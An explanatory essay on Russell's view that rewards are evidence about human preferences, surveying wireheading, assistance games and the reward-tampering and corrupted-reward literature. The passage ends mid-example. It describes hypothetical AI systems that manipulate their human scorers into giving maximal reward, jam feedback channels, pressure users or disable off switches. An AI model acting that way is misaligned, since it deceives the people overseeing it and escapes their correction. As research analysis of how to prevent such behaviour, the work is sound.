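# Russell's argument that rewards are evidence about preferences, not the goal itself

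## What does Russell claim, and what problem is the claim meant to solve?

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author with Peter Norvig of a well-known textbook on artificial intelligence. Since 2017 he has argued that his field misinterprets the rewards used in reinforcement learning, a way of training machines by trial and error. A reward is a number that a person or a program sends the machine after each action, and the machine learns to make those numbers large. Russell holds that the reward is only evidence about what people want. A machine designed on that understanding would gain nothing by seizing control of the reward, because a number it had written itself would give it no information about what people want.

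Russell's argument depends on distinguishing two things that are both usually called "reward." The reward signal is the number a learning agent receives as feedback. The true reward is how well an outcome satisfies the human's preferences, which the agent cannot observe directly.

### Reinforcement learning

The standard formal account is in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. An agent (the learner) and an environment (everything outside it) interact in discrete time steps. At step t the agent receives a description of the environment's state, S_t, and picks an action, A_t. One step later it receives a number, R_{t+1}, and finds itself in a new state. A function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability of each next state and each reward, given the present state and action. The agent's goal is to maximise its expected return,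 which in the simplest case is just the sum of the numbers still to come:

G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + … + R_T

One of Sutton and Barto's examples is an office robot that collects empty soda cans. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the charge is low, go home to recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. The robot learns when to recharge from these rewards, without being told.

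In their textbook, Sutton and Barto describe the reward signal as the designer's "way of communicating to the agent what you want achieved", which is close to Russell's own view. In the mathematics, though, the signal is itself the goal, and the agent maximises it. To prevent the agent from simply changing its own reward, they stipulate that the reward computation "must be beyond [the agent's] ability to change arbitrarily", because that computation defines the task. The stipulation is harmless for the can robot, since none of its three actions affects whatever counts the cans.

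### Wireheading

An agent is wireheading when it takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing its task. The word comes from animal experiments. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) recounts how researchers in the 1950s let rats press a lever that sent electric current into the rats' brains. The rats pressed it without stopping to eat or drink until they collapsed.

Russell then asks whether the same could happen to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017. AlphaGo gets a signal of +1 for a win. Its world is the 361 points of a Go board, and it can only place stones. The code that decides who has won is outside that world and no move can change it, so AlphaGo cannot wirehead. But Russell attributes this to an artificial separation between the program and its surroundings, and to AlphaGo not being very intelligent.

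Russell imagines AlphaGo++, a version of AlphaGo with roughly human-level intelligence. In training it plays near-copies of itself, so it wins about half its games however good it becomes. It also can't explain everything it observes from the board alone, such as where the opponent's moves come from. AlphaGo++ experiments and works out that it runs on a computer, that other entities exist beyond the board, and that it can send them messages through patterns of stones. Eventually it persuades them to reprogram the reward signal so that it always gets +1. If a loss originally gives −1, a hundred games with the original signal have an expected total reward of about 0, while a hundred games after the reprogramming give 100, so an agent that maximises total reward prefers to have the signal reprogrammed.

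Russell offers this fanciful story as a thought experiment, but the problem it illustrates requires only two conditions. Some action must affect the process that produces the signal, and the agent's model of the world must be good enough to find that action. The first condition is easy to meet when a person supplies the signal, since people respond to what machines do. Russell expects a capable enough system to work out how to control its human scorers and force them to give maximal rewards at all times.

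Wireheading differs from the more familiar failure of rewarding the wrong thing. In an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt dumps the dirt and cleans it up again. The reward signal works as designed, and a better-designed reward would fix the problem, but it would not help against an agent that can overwrite the signal itself.

### The diagnosis and the two parts of the claim

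In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 book chapter, Russell argues that people could not align a machine with their wishes simply by sending it reward signals. People may be unable to put an accurate number on an outcome, even one they have just experienced. More fundamentally, the formal model assumes that the signal reaches the agent from outside the environment. In reality, the human and the robot are both inside it, and the robot can raise its score by modifying the human.

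The phrase "outside the environment" is confusing because Sutton and Barto say that rewards come from the environment, but the disagreement is mostly about wording. Sutton and Barto place the reward computation in the environment and treat it as off limits to the agent, while Russell objects that nothing physical is off limits. Once the state s includes the condition of the scoring device, or of the person holding it, p(s′, r | s, a) covers states in which the device is stuck at its maximum, and under ordinary reinforcement learning the agent's best policy is to reach those states.

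Russell argues that an environment "cannot supply actual reward to an agent", only information about reward. A person who scores a robot is choosing a number, and that choice is evidence, possibly noisy, about the person's preferences. Russell draws two conclusions, which rest on different grounds.

A robot that modifies the source of its information to mask the underlying signal "can only be worse off". If the robot jams the scorer's keypad so that it always transmits a 10, it changes neither the scorer's preferences nor how well it serves them, but it loses its means of learning about those preferences. This conclusion depends on the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to choose after seeing a signal than without it.

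The other conclusion is about changing the person's preferences. Suppose the robot leaves the keypad alone and persuades the scorer to love whatever it happens to do. The scorer now gives 10s sincerely, and the robot can still learn the scorer's present preferences perfectly well, so the argument about masking does not cover this case. Russell handles it by stipulation. If the formulation requires the robot to maximise the human's *original* reward function, the robot gains nothing by giving the human a new one that is easier to satisfy. I would add that it does the robot some harm, because its goal is still the original function and the only person who could report on that function now reports on a different one. Without that requirement, a robot that aimed at whatever its owner preferred at the time would benefit from changing those preferences. Russell thinks something similar has already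 happened. He argues in *Human Compatible* that social media algorithms, which maximise clicks, change their users' preferences so that the clicks become easier to predict.

### From the slides to the book

Russell's slides for a 2016 colloquium, *AI: The Story So Far*, already describe a robot that is uncertain about human values and a cooperative game between robot and human, but they don't mention reward signals. The claim appears in January 2017, on a single slide of *Provably Beneficial AI*. Russell argues there that an agent whose rewards come from the environment will hijack the mechanism that generates them. He concludes that the mathematical framework is wrong, because "reward signals are not actual rewards". A signal is a human action that provides information, and an agent that hijacks the signal loses that information. A second set of slides from the same month, *A Brief Summary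 of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, shortens this to say that a signal provides "information not reward". Neither January set mentions changing the human's preferences, which Russell took up in the chapter.

*Human Compatible* has the fullest account of the problem and a shorter version of the remedy. Russell compares true reward to brownie points in heaven and the reward signal to, at best, a tally of them. The signal "reports on (rather than constitutes)" the accumulation of reward. Taking over the mechanism that produces the signal "simply loses information", so a rational learner that respects the distinction has an incentive to avoid any kind of wireheading. The passage leaves out the conclusion about changed preferences and stretches the conclusion about masking. The slides and the chapter define a signal as something a human does, but AlphaGo's signal comes from code, so applying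 the conclusion to AlphaGo takes an extra step.

Eight months before the January slides, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter had already proposed agents that use the reward signal to learn a utility function, a measure of how desirable each outcome is, instead of maximising the signal itself. Russell cites their paper, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), in his notes to the book as one possible solution.

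### The three principles and the assistance game

In the book the claim sits within a general recipe for designing machines, which Russell gives as three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

The 2017 chapter contains an earlier version of the argument that uses the word "values". Russell switched to "preferences" because readers took "values" to mean that he wanted to install a moral code.

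Russell's account of reward signals applies his third principle to one narrow kind of human behaviour, giving a score. It needs the first principle just as much, because a machine whose objective was the score would pursue the score itself. It also needs the second, since a machine already certain of human preferences would learn nothing from the score and so lose nothing by blocking it.

AI researchers had largely neglected uncertainty about objectives, and Russell suggests a technical reason in the chapter, which is that such uncertainty makes no difference in a standard decision problem. If an agent considers several reward functions possible and will never get more evidence about them, its best policy is the one for their probability-weighted average, so it can treat that average as the known reward function. This no longer holds when the agent can get evidence along the way, because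 it can then ask or watch before it commits itself. Reward signals are one example of such evidence in the January slides.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had by then given these ideas a mathematical form, with Russell as a co-author. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to the reward function that would explain it. A robot that did this naively, and adopted what it inferred, would watch its owner make coffee and end up wanting coffee. The cooperative version, CIRL for short, avoids this by making human and robot players in one game with one payoff. Russell now calls such games assistance games. The definition has these parts:

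- a set of world states, s;
- actions for the human, a^H, and for the robot, a^R;
- a rule T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) that gives the probability of each next state;
- a set of possible reward parameters, θ, which encode what the human wants;
- a reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ);
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, and a discount factor for later rewards.

The game starts with a state and a θ drawn at random. Both players know the distribution they are drawn from, but only the human observes θ. At each step, both see the state, act, see what the other did, and receive the same payoff R(s, a^H, a^R; θ). Rohin Shah, who summarised the book for the Alignment Newsletter, points out that this solves the coffee problem because the model includes both players, so the payoff can increase when the human drinks coffee without increasing when the robot does.

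The robot "receives" a payoff only in the sense that the payoff accumulates, like the brownie points in heaven. The robot never observes it, because the formal definition makes the robot's policy depend only on past states and actions. Since θ stays fixed throughout, the robot also cannot raise its payoff by giving the human new preferences. The game's definition therefore includes the stipulation about original preferences.

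A toy example from the paper, which Russell works through in the book, shows how an ordinary action can communicate a person's preferences. Harriet, the human, can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie, the robot, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ dollars to Harriet and a staple 1 − θ, and Robbie at first considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. Suppose Harriet values a paperclip at 45 cents and a staple at 55. On her own she would make two staples, worth $1.10. With Robbie watching, she makes one of each, worth $1.00, because this leads him to make 50 of each, worth $50 to her. Two staples would have led him to make 90 more, worth $49.50. She gives up 10 cents from her own output to gain 50 cents from his. At the game's equilibrium, she makes one of each whenever she values a paperclip at between 44.6 and 55.4 cents. As Hadfield-Menell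 and colleagues remark, the shared payoff gives both players the incentive, so Harriet teaches and Robbie learns without being instructed to.

Now replace the office supplies with a keypad. If Harriet presses 9, she produces nothing, and apart from her effort the press has no direct effect on the payoff. All its importance lies in what it reveals about θ. To use it Robbie needs a likelihood model, an assumption about how probable each number is, given what Harriet wants and what state the world is in. Bayes' rule does the rest:

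P(θ | number, s) ∝ P(number | θ, s) · P(θ)

In this game, a reward signal is a move by the player who knows θ, just as making a staple was. If Robbie forced a reward of 9, that reward would be equally probable under every θ, so it would not change his beliefs, provided his likelihood model accounted for the forcing. The main objections to Russell's argument challenge this condition.

### Written reward functions as evidence

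AlphaGo's reward signal comes from code, not from a person pressing a key. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), again including Russell, extend the argument to such cases. They argue that writing a reward function is also a human action, so the function is an observation about what its designer wants and needs its own likelihood model.

Their example is Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function with grass and dirt in mind. Then the robot meets lava. Her function gives lava some arbitrary value, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive straight in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that a designer is more likely to write a given function the better the behaviour it produces *in the environment she designed it for*, as judged by her true preferences.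 Write w̃ for the function Alice wrote, w* for the one she meant and M̃ for the training environment:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × the expected true reward, under w*, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃)

The number β expresses how good a designer the robot assumes Alice is. Applying Bayes' rule to the formula gives a distribution over what she meant. Because M̃ contained no lava, an Alice who dreads lava and an Alice who has no view on it would have been equally likely to write this function. The robot therefore remains as unsure about her view of lava as it was at the start.

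In a simulated grid world called Lavaland, a robot that treated its reward as evidence about preferences went around the lava, while one that took the reward literally went through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues produced the detour by combining uncertainty about the reward with risk-averse planning, which avoids states whose value the robot is unsure of. An equally uncertain robot that maximised expected reward could still have entered the lava if its average estimate of the lava's value was neutral.

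## Why would tampering not pay for an agent that reads rewards as evidence?

Suppose Harriet wants either product A or product B. Robbie doesn't know which, but he gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. He will make one batch, which is worth 1 to her if it is the product she wants and 0 otherwise. Before that, he can show her a sample of A. She scores it on a keypad, where 1 means she wants A and 0 means she doesn't, and she presses the correct key 90% of the time. Robbie can also jam the keypad so that it always transmits a 1.

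With an honest keypad there are four possible cases, with these probabilities:

| | Score is 1 | Score is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Harriet wants A | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Harriet wants B | 0.04 | 0.36 |

If Robbie makes A after a 1 and B after a 0, he picks the right product with probability 0.54 + 0.36 = 0.9. If he jams the keypad, a 1 arrives whichever product Harriet wants, so he learns nothing. His best choice is then A, which is right with probability 0.6. Jamming lowers his chance of picking the right product by 0.3, which is the value of the information in Harriet's score.

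Unlike Robbie, a robot built to maximise the signal jams the keypad, because it expects a score of 1 from the jammed keypad and only 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58 from the unjammed one. It can have exactly the same beliefs about Harriet and the keypad as Robbie and differ only in its objective.

### Free information never hurts

Robbie's loss follows from the general theorem that free information never has negative value to a single rational agent. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms credits the standard proof to a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good. Skyrms also found a version of it in unpublished manuscript pages Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

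The proof is short. For each act a and signal k, take the cases in which the signal is k, multiply the payoff of a in each case by the probability of that case, and add up the results. Call the total v(a, k). An agent that sees the signal can pick the best act for each k separately, while an agent that doesn't see it must pick one act for every k. The first can always copy the second, so

Σ_k max_a v(a, k) ≥ max_a Σ_k v(a, k)

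For Robbie, the left side is 0.54 + 0.36 = 0.9. The right side is the larger of 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.6 (always make A) and 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4 (always make B), so it is 0.6. Ahmed and Salow compare this to tax policy in *Don't Look Now*. A government that can choose the best tax regime for each state does at least as well as one that must impose a single regime on the whole country.

The theorem applies only when the information is free, meaning that getting it takes nothing from the agent, including time and other opportunities. Looking must also not change what the agent is looking at. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. The agent must expect to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. Finally, the theorem covers only one agent deciding alone, because in a game the other player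 may react to what the agent knows.

Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can fail even for a careful agent if the agent cannot tell exactly what evidence it has received. Their example is an unmarked clock whose hand can point in 60 directions. If the hand is at 53, an observer who glances at it can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so the glance makes the observer favour "even" when the truth is "odd". When the hand is at an even position, the glance makes the observer favour "odd". Someone about to bet on odd or even therefore does better not to look. Harriet's keypad avoids this problem because its two keys are distinct, but a robot that read her approval from her face might still face it.

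### When the signal is worth nothing

The two sides of the inequality are equal when the same act is best after every signal. Suppose Robbie starts out 95% sure that Harriet wants A, and the score is correct 90% of the time. A score of 0 lowers his confidence to 68%, so he still makes A. His expected value is 0.95 with or without the score, so he is indifferent to losing it. With this signal, the same is true whenever he starts out more than 90% sure that she wants A.

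Because he is indifferent, he has no reason to jam the keypad or to protect it. If waiting for Harriet's score lowered his payoff even slightly, he would skip it. Scores are valuable to him only if some evidence still to come could change what he does, which can happen when he expects more than one score. Two zeros in a row, with independent errors, would lower his confidence in A to 19% and change his choice, so the chance to collect two scores raises his expected payoff from 0.95 to 0.981.

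Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called his objection based on this limit the problem of fully updated deference. Once an agent that is uncertain about human preferences has learned all it can, it behaves as if it had a known reward function and has the usual reasons to disable its off switch. An agent that foresees this may resist being switched off even earlier, so that it can finish learning and act on the result. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes a comic version, in which an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips and is uncertain only about which colour humans would like best, so nothing it learns about colours would correct the plan.

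Rohin Shah replies that the argument is a problem only if the agent's beliefs about the reward function are wrong. If they are right, an agent with nothing left to learn already knows that people like to be happy and don't like to be killed, and acting on that knowledge should turn out well. The objection therefore holds only if nobody can write down even a reasonable starting distribution over reward functions, which Shah considers quite a strong claim. Russell answers that the agent should never give any hypothesis zero probability. It could begin with simple hypotheses and add more complicated ones as the simple ones fail to explain the data. Shah thinks this could work in principle but may take too much computation, and it is unclear how it would handle preferences that change over time.

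I don't think the two sides disagree about the mathematics. If Robbie became 95% confident that Harriet wants A by watching her carefully, his lack of interest in her score is harmless. If his designer set that confidence by mistake and she actually wants B, he will make A even if she presses 0. While an agent is uncertain, it has a reason to protect the reward signal because it needs the information. After that, the outcome depends on whether it has learned the right preferences.

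The theorem also covers only the agent's source of information, not the human's control over the agent. The off-switch game is an assistance game in which a robot can act, shut down or wait for the human to decide. An uncertain robot does well to wait if the human is rational. But according to *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a robot that already knows what the human will decide is ambivalent about asking. Shah adds that the game ends after one decision, while real interactions continue. A robot might therefore disable the switch, do something it is confident is harmless, and keep learning by watching the human. Shah doesn't consider this outcome obviously bad, but it shows that an agent can value human feedback and still refuse to be switched off.

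### Why a Bayesian agent cannot plan to persuade itself

There is another way in which tampering might seem to pay. Instead of blocking the evidence, Robbie could arrange for it to favour whichever product is easier to make. A coherent Bayesian cannot expect this to work, because the average of its possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely it is to end up with each, equals its present belief:

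Σ_k P(k) · P(A | k) = P(A)

With the original prior of 0.6, Robbie has a 58% chance of seeing a 1 and becoming 93.1% sure of A, and a 42% chance of seeing a 0 and becoming 14.3% sure. Weighted by those chances, his confidence averages 0.6, the same as his prior. If a plan were certain to raise his confidence, it would have to do so as soon as he adopted it.

A gullible robot might know that it can jam the keypad but still treat every 1 it receives as if Harriet had pressed it. After jamming, it would be 93.1% sure of A. If it judged plans by the success it would expect after carrying them out, it would prefer jamming (0.931) to honest scoring (0.9), although it would be right only 60% of the time after jamming. It would tamper even though it uses the signal only to learn about preferences, as Russell recommends.

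In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) analysed this failure and proposed a constraint to prevent it. Their agent has two sets of beliefs, B and C. B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will observe reward r in state s, allowing for any jammed sensors. C is a distribution over utility functions, which implies a probability C(r | s) that r is the correct reward for state s. The agent learns by applying Bayes' rule to C, treating the observed reward as the correct one.

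Everitt and Hutter show that, without a constraint, an agent that reads rewards as evidence behaves exactly like an ordinary reward maximiser. In their example, a chess agent gives probability 2/3 to the true utility function, under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to a function under which losing is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. The agent can lose on purpose and set its sensor to report a reward of 1. It will then conclude that losing was the goal, so it values this plan at 1, compared with 0 for staying in a neutral position.

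The constraint allows only actions after which the two sets of beliefs agree, so that B(r | s) = C(r | s) in every state the action might lead to. Losing with a jammed sensor fails the test, because the agent is certain to observe a 1 but gives only a 1/3 chance that losing deserves one. Among the permitted actions, expected future beliefs equal present beliefs, and the value of an action reduces to

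V(a) = Σ_{s,u} B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

The observed reward is no longer part of the calculation, so the agent judges losing by its present beliefs, at (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(1) = −1/3, and prefers the neutral position. It can still learn from the reward that actually arrives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to opening a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't tell you whether there is milk inside, but seeing milk should. Tampering is like holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you look.

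One advantage is that the designer doesn't have to list which actions count as wireheading. But the proof only covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and it requires the two sets of beliefs to agree whenever the sensor is accurate. In a simulation with 20 states, the ordinary agent always chose a state where the sensor was rigged to give the maximum reward, while the constrained agent usually had only states with accurate sensors to choose from.

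### Learning that the agent cannot influence

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) generalized this idea in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask. They call such a process riggable. In an unriggable process, the agent's actions don't change the reward function it can expect to end up with.

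That condition is still too weak. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent's goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal without changing sides. Whether or not it does, the goal is equally likely to be a win for White or a win for Black, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains by reversing the goal, since losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

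An *uninfluenceable* process rules this out as well. The correct reward function R depends only on facts about the environment μ, and the agent's history h matters only as evidence about which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

If both parents are bound to agree, the child's question is uninfluenceable, because the answer is settled before the child asks either one. The same is true in an assistance game, because θ, which represents the human's preferences, never changes during play.

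Armstrong and colleagues tested the difference in a small grid world, with money in one square and a stethoscope in another. In one version, the agent knew that both parents would answer "doctor". But its goal changed only when it heard an answer, and until then it weighted the two careers equally. It therefore avoided both parents and went straight for the money. It valued this at 4.9, but the true reward was −0.1. An agent with an uninfluenceable learning process collected the stethoscope and got 0.9. A Bayesian agent that treated the parents' answers as evidence would have had no reason to avoid hearing what it already knew.

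The drawback is that designers have to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

### What remains for the agent to want

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues give the fullest analysis in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021, first released in 2019). They ask when an agent has an *instrumental goal* to tamper, meaning that it can tamper and that doing so would increase the reward it is maximising.

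Their tool is the causal influence diagram, a graph of causes and effects. Square nodes are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the rewards it maximises, and round nodes are everything else. Solid arrows show causal influence, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. Two rules do most of the work:

- An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards.
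- If every path from that thing to a reward passes through the agent's own later decisions, the only reason to influence it is to make it more informative.

The diagrams can rule an incentive out, but they cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only a possible influence.

The running example is a grid world in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds. Two special tiles hold the reward for a rock and the reward for a diamond, and each switches between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on it. At the start the program wrongly rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects both settings. Everitt and colleagues compare several designs, four of which behave as follows:

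| Agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Maximises the signal | Sets both tiles to +1, then gathers rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current reward function and plans for later changes to it | Avoids the user and the tiles, gathers rocks |
| Uses its current reward function and ignores later changes | Doesn't avoid the user or alter the tiles, gathers diamonds |
| Direct learning | Visits the user as soon as possible, gathers diamonds |

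The two middle designs are forms of *current-reward-function optimisation*. The agent scores every future it considers with its current reward function, so a future does not score higher just because the agent has rewritten that function. An agent that anticipates changes to the function will protect the current one, including any mistakes in it. An agent that plans as if it would control all its later actions has no reason to block or seek a correction.

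Direct learning is the design closest to Russell's proposal, and Everitt and colleagues give the assistance game as an instance of it. The agent maximises the intended reward function itself and treats whatever the user provides as data about it. The diagram contains no programmed reward function for the agent to corrupt. What remains is the data, and Everitt and colleagues make three assumptions about them:

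- **Assumption 1′.** The data are private to the agent and do not directly affect the state of the world. This would fail if other people saw Harriet's scores and acted on them.
- **Assumption 2′.** The data carry no information about how the world will change, only about the intended reward function. This would fail if Harriet's preferences also shaped events directly, because her scores would then help Robbie to predict those events.
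- **Assumption 3′.** The rewards do not depend on the data. This would fail if Harriet cared about the scores themselves, for instance because she hated giving low ones.

Under the first and third assumptions, the data can affect the rewards only through the agent's own later actions, so the agent's only reason to influence the data is to make them more informative. Under the second, the data can be informative only about the intended reward function. This gives Claim 4, that the only instrumental goal a direct learning agent may have for the data is to make them more informative about that function.

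Claim 4 is the most precise version of Russell's conclusion about masking. Its assumptions fit a keypad better than they fit human behaviour in general. When Harriet made staples to show Robbie what she wanted, the staples were evidence, but they were also part of the world and worth money to her, so the assumptions did not hold. Robbie could then have had reasons other than learning to influence her behaviour. The claim also assumes that the agent interprets its data correctly, which depends on a likelihood model that the designer has to supply.

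Even where the assumptions hold, Everitt and colleagues concede that such an agent might forcefully interrogate the user to learn more about their preferences. They therefore rate Claim 4 as somewhat weaker than their result for the agent that ignores later changes. That agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function. They suggest combining the two designs, so that the agent learns about the user's preferences but does not resist if the user replaces the learning process.

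In the keypad example, Robbie has an incentive to interrogate Harriet. If he could pressure her into answering with perfect accuracy, his expected payoff from the batch would rise from 0.9 to 1. Her true reward includes her dislike of being pressured, but Robbie counts that dislike against the plan only to the extent that he already suspects it.

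## Can the agent recognise a signal that has been corrupted?

Russell's conclusion about masking applies to an agent that knows it is tampering. If Robbie jams Harriet's keypad, he knows where the resulting 1s come from and learns nothing from them. But sensors also fail by accident, and Robbie may then mistake a false score for a real one. Because he values information, he would avoid the faulty sensor if he knew about it, but this doesn't protect him while he believes the sensor is informative.

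### A broken meter

Suppose Robbie carries a meter that reports whether Harriet likes the current state of the world. He thinks one particular state has a 10% chance of being what she wants. He expects the meter to give its highest reading 90% of the time in a state she wants and 10% of the time in a state she doesn't. In fact, she doesn't want this state, and the meter is stuck at its highest reading there.

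Robbie uses Bayes' rule to update his belief, starting with odds of 1 to 9 that Harriet wants the state. A top mark is nine times as probable if she wants it as if she doesn't, so each one multiplies the odds by 9. After one top mark the odds are even, which is a belief of 0.5. After two they are 9 to 1, a belief of 0.9. Robbie would now turn down a state he knows is worth 0.6 to her and stay in his current state, which is worth nothing to her.

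This is consistent with the rule that a Bayesian agent cannot expect to shift its own beliefs in a chosen direction. Before the first reading, Robbie expects top marks with probability 0.18, and his expected belief after the reading is 0.1, the same as his current belief. He goes to the state to learn about it, and the meter's reading misleads him.

Now suppose Robbie's likelihood model includes the fault, perhaps because he broke the meter himself. Under that model, top marks are certain whether or not Harriet wants the state, so his belief stays at 0.1 however many he sees.

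Robbie might instead only suspect a fault. If he gives a 10% chance that the meter always shows top marks in this state, his belief rises to 0.35 after one reading and 0.46 after two. It later falls to 0.31 after ten readings and 0.19 after twenty, because a working meter with independent errors would probably have shown a lower mark by then. This Robbie never gives up the state worth 0.6. He has the same objective and readings as the Robbie who trusted the meter, and differs only in his likelihood model.

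### When any corruption is possible

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) put this problem in a general form. Their *corrupt reward MDP* is a standard Markov decision process with two reward functions. Ṙ(s) is the true reward of state s, and R̂(s) is the reward the agent observes there. A corruption function C connects them:

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

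*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* gives the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. While the robot is in the shower, the sensor shows a reward of 1 whatever the true reward is. Taking enough readings would average out ordinary noise, but not this error, because it is the same every time.

They measure an agent's performance by its *regret*, the amount by which its total true reward falls short of what an agent that knew the environment could have obtained. Their first result, a No Free Lunch theorem, is that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, no agent can bring its worst-case regret below half of the worst regret any agent could have.

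The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. In the mirror world a state with true reward x has true reward 1 − x instead, and the corruption function undoes the swap, so the agent observes exactly the same numbers. It therefore behaves in the same way in both. Suppose it collects a total true reward of G over t steps in the original world, where the best policy would collect M and the worst m. In the mirror world it collects t − G, and the best policy there collects t − m. Its two regrets are

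M − G and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. Choosing the world where M − m is largest gives the theorem.

So avoiding the shower is no safer for the robot than staying in it, because if it bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes could be the corrupt one. Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, since a signal that could have been corrupted in any way has no connection with the true reward. An agent can learn from a signal only if its designer assumes something about how the signal is corrupted.

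### A Bayesian agent that tries to correct for corruption

They next add assumptions that help the agent. The designers may guarantee that certain states are safe from corruption, and at most q of the remaining states, called risky, are corrupt. The agent can reach every state and stay there as long as it chooses. At least half of the risky states have a true reward of at least 1/2.

They compare two Bayesian agents under these assumptions. One maximises the observed reward. The other maximises the expected true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence, as Russell recommends. Their Theorem 16 shows that in some of these environments, both agents have an average regret per step of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states, that is 0.99 out of a maximum of 1.

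The reward maximiser fails because it heads for the state with the highest observed reward, even if that state is corrupt. The other agent fails because it too must eventually settle on a state. Once it has visited every state and observed the rewards, it chooses the state that looks best given its prior. But another environment, with only two corrupt states, produces the same observed rewards even though the chosen state has the lowest true reward and a different state has a true reward of 1. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart, so it makes the same choice in both. Everitt and colleagues conclude that using the reward as evidence is "no magic bullet".

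The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show that an agent that treats rewards as evidence usually fails. With an accurate prior, such an agent would still do as well on average as its information allows, and the environment in which it fails might be one it rightly considers improbable. The theorem does rule out a guarantee that treating rewards as evidence will be enough, whatever the prior.

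The experiments in the paper test a different remedy, which is to optimise less hard. A *quantilising* agent picks at random among all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of going to the highest. The test environment is a grid of 25 tiles. One tile is corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles have a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles have 0.1. Everitt and colleagues ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, mostly takes the action with the highest estimated value, while its softmax version chooses more randomly. The average rewards per step were:

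| Agent | Observed, 1 goal tile | True, 1 goal tile | Observed, 4 goal tiles | True, 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.923 | 0.009 | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.671 | 0.035 | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.2 | 0.838 | 0.378 | 0.918 | 0.738 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantiliser's results were close to those expected from choosing at random among the tiles above the threshold. Four of these were goal tiles and one was corrupt, so it should pick a goal four times in five, for an average true reward of about 0.72. Its results varied widely between runs because a run that settled on the corrupt tile received almost no true reward. None of the agents treated the reward as evidence, so the experiments are relevant to Theorem 16 only for the agent that maximises the signal.

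### The same failure in an assistance game

An assistance game has no reward signal to corrupt, since the robot learns by watching the human act. Researchers disagreed over whether this protects the robot. According to Everitt and colleagues, some argued in informal discussions that a CIRL agent has no incentive to corrupt a signal that is only evidence. Others replied that human actions are also a signal that depends on the true reward, so they are equally open to corruption. In 2017 Everitt and Krakovna worked out an example in which a CIRL agent is misled.

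There are two states, 1 and 2. In either state, Robbie can go to state 1, go to state 2, or let Harriet choose. Harriet prefers state 1. When the two of them are in state 2 and Robbie lets her choose, she tries to move to state 1 and succeeds half the time. But Robbie's sensors are corrupt in state 2, and he always sees her trying to stay. He has two explanations for what he sees:

- Harriet prefers state 1, his sensors are corrupt in state 2, and her attempts to leave work half the time.
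- Harriet prefers state 2, his sensors are fine, and her attempts to stay fail half the time.

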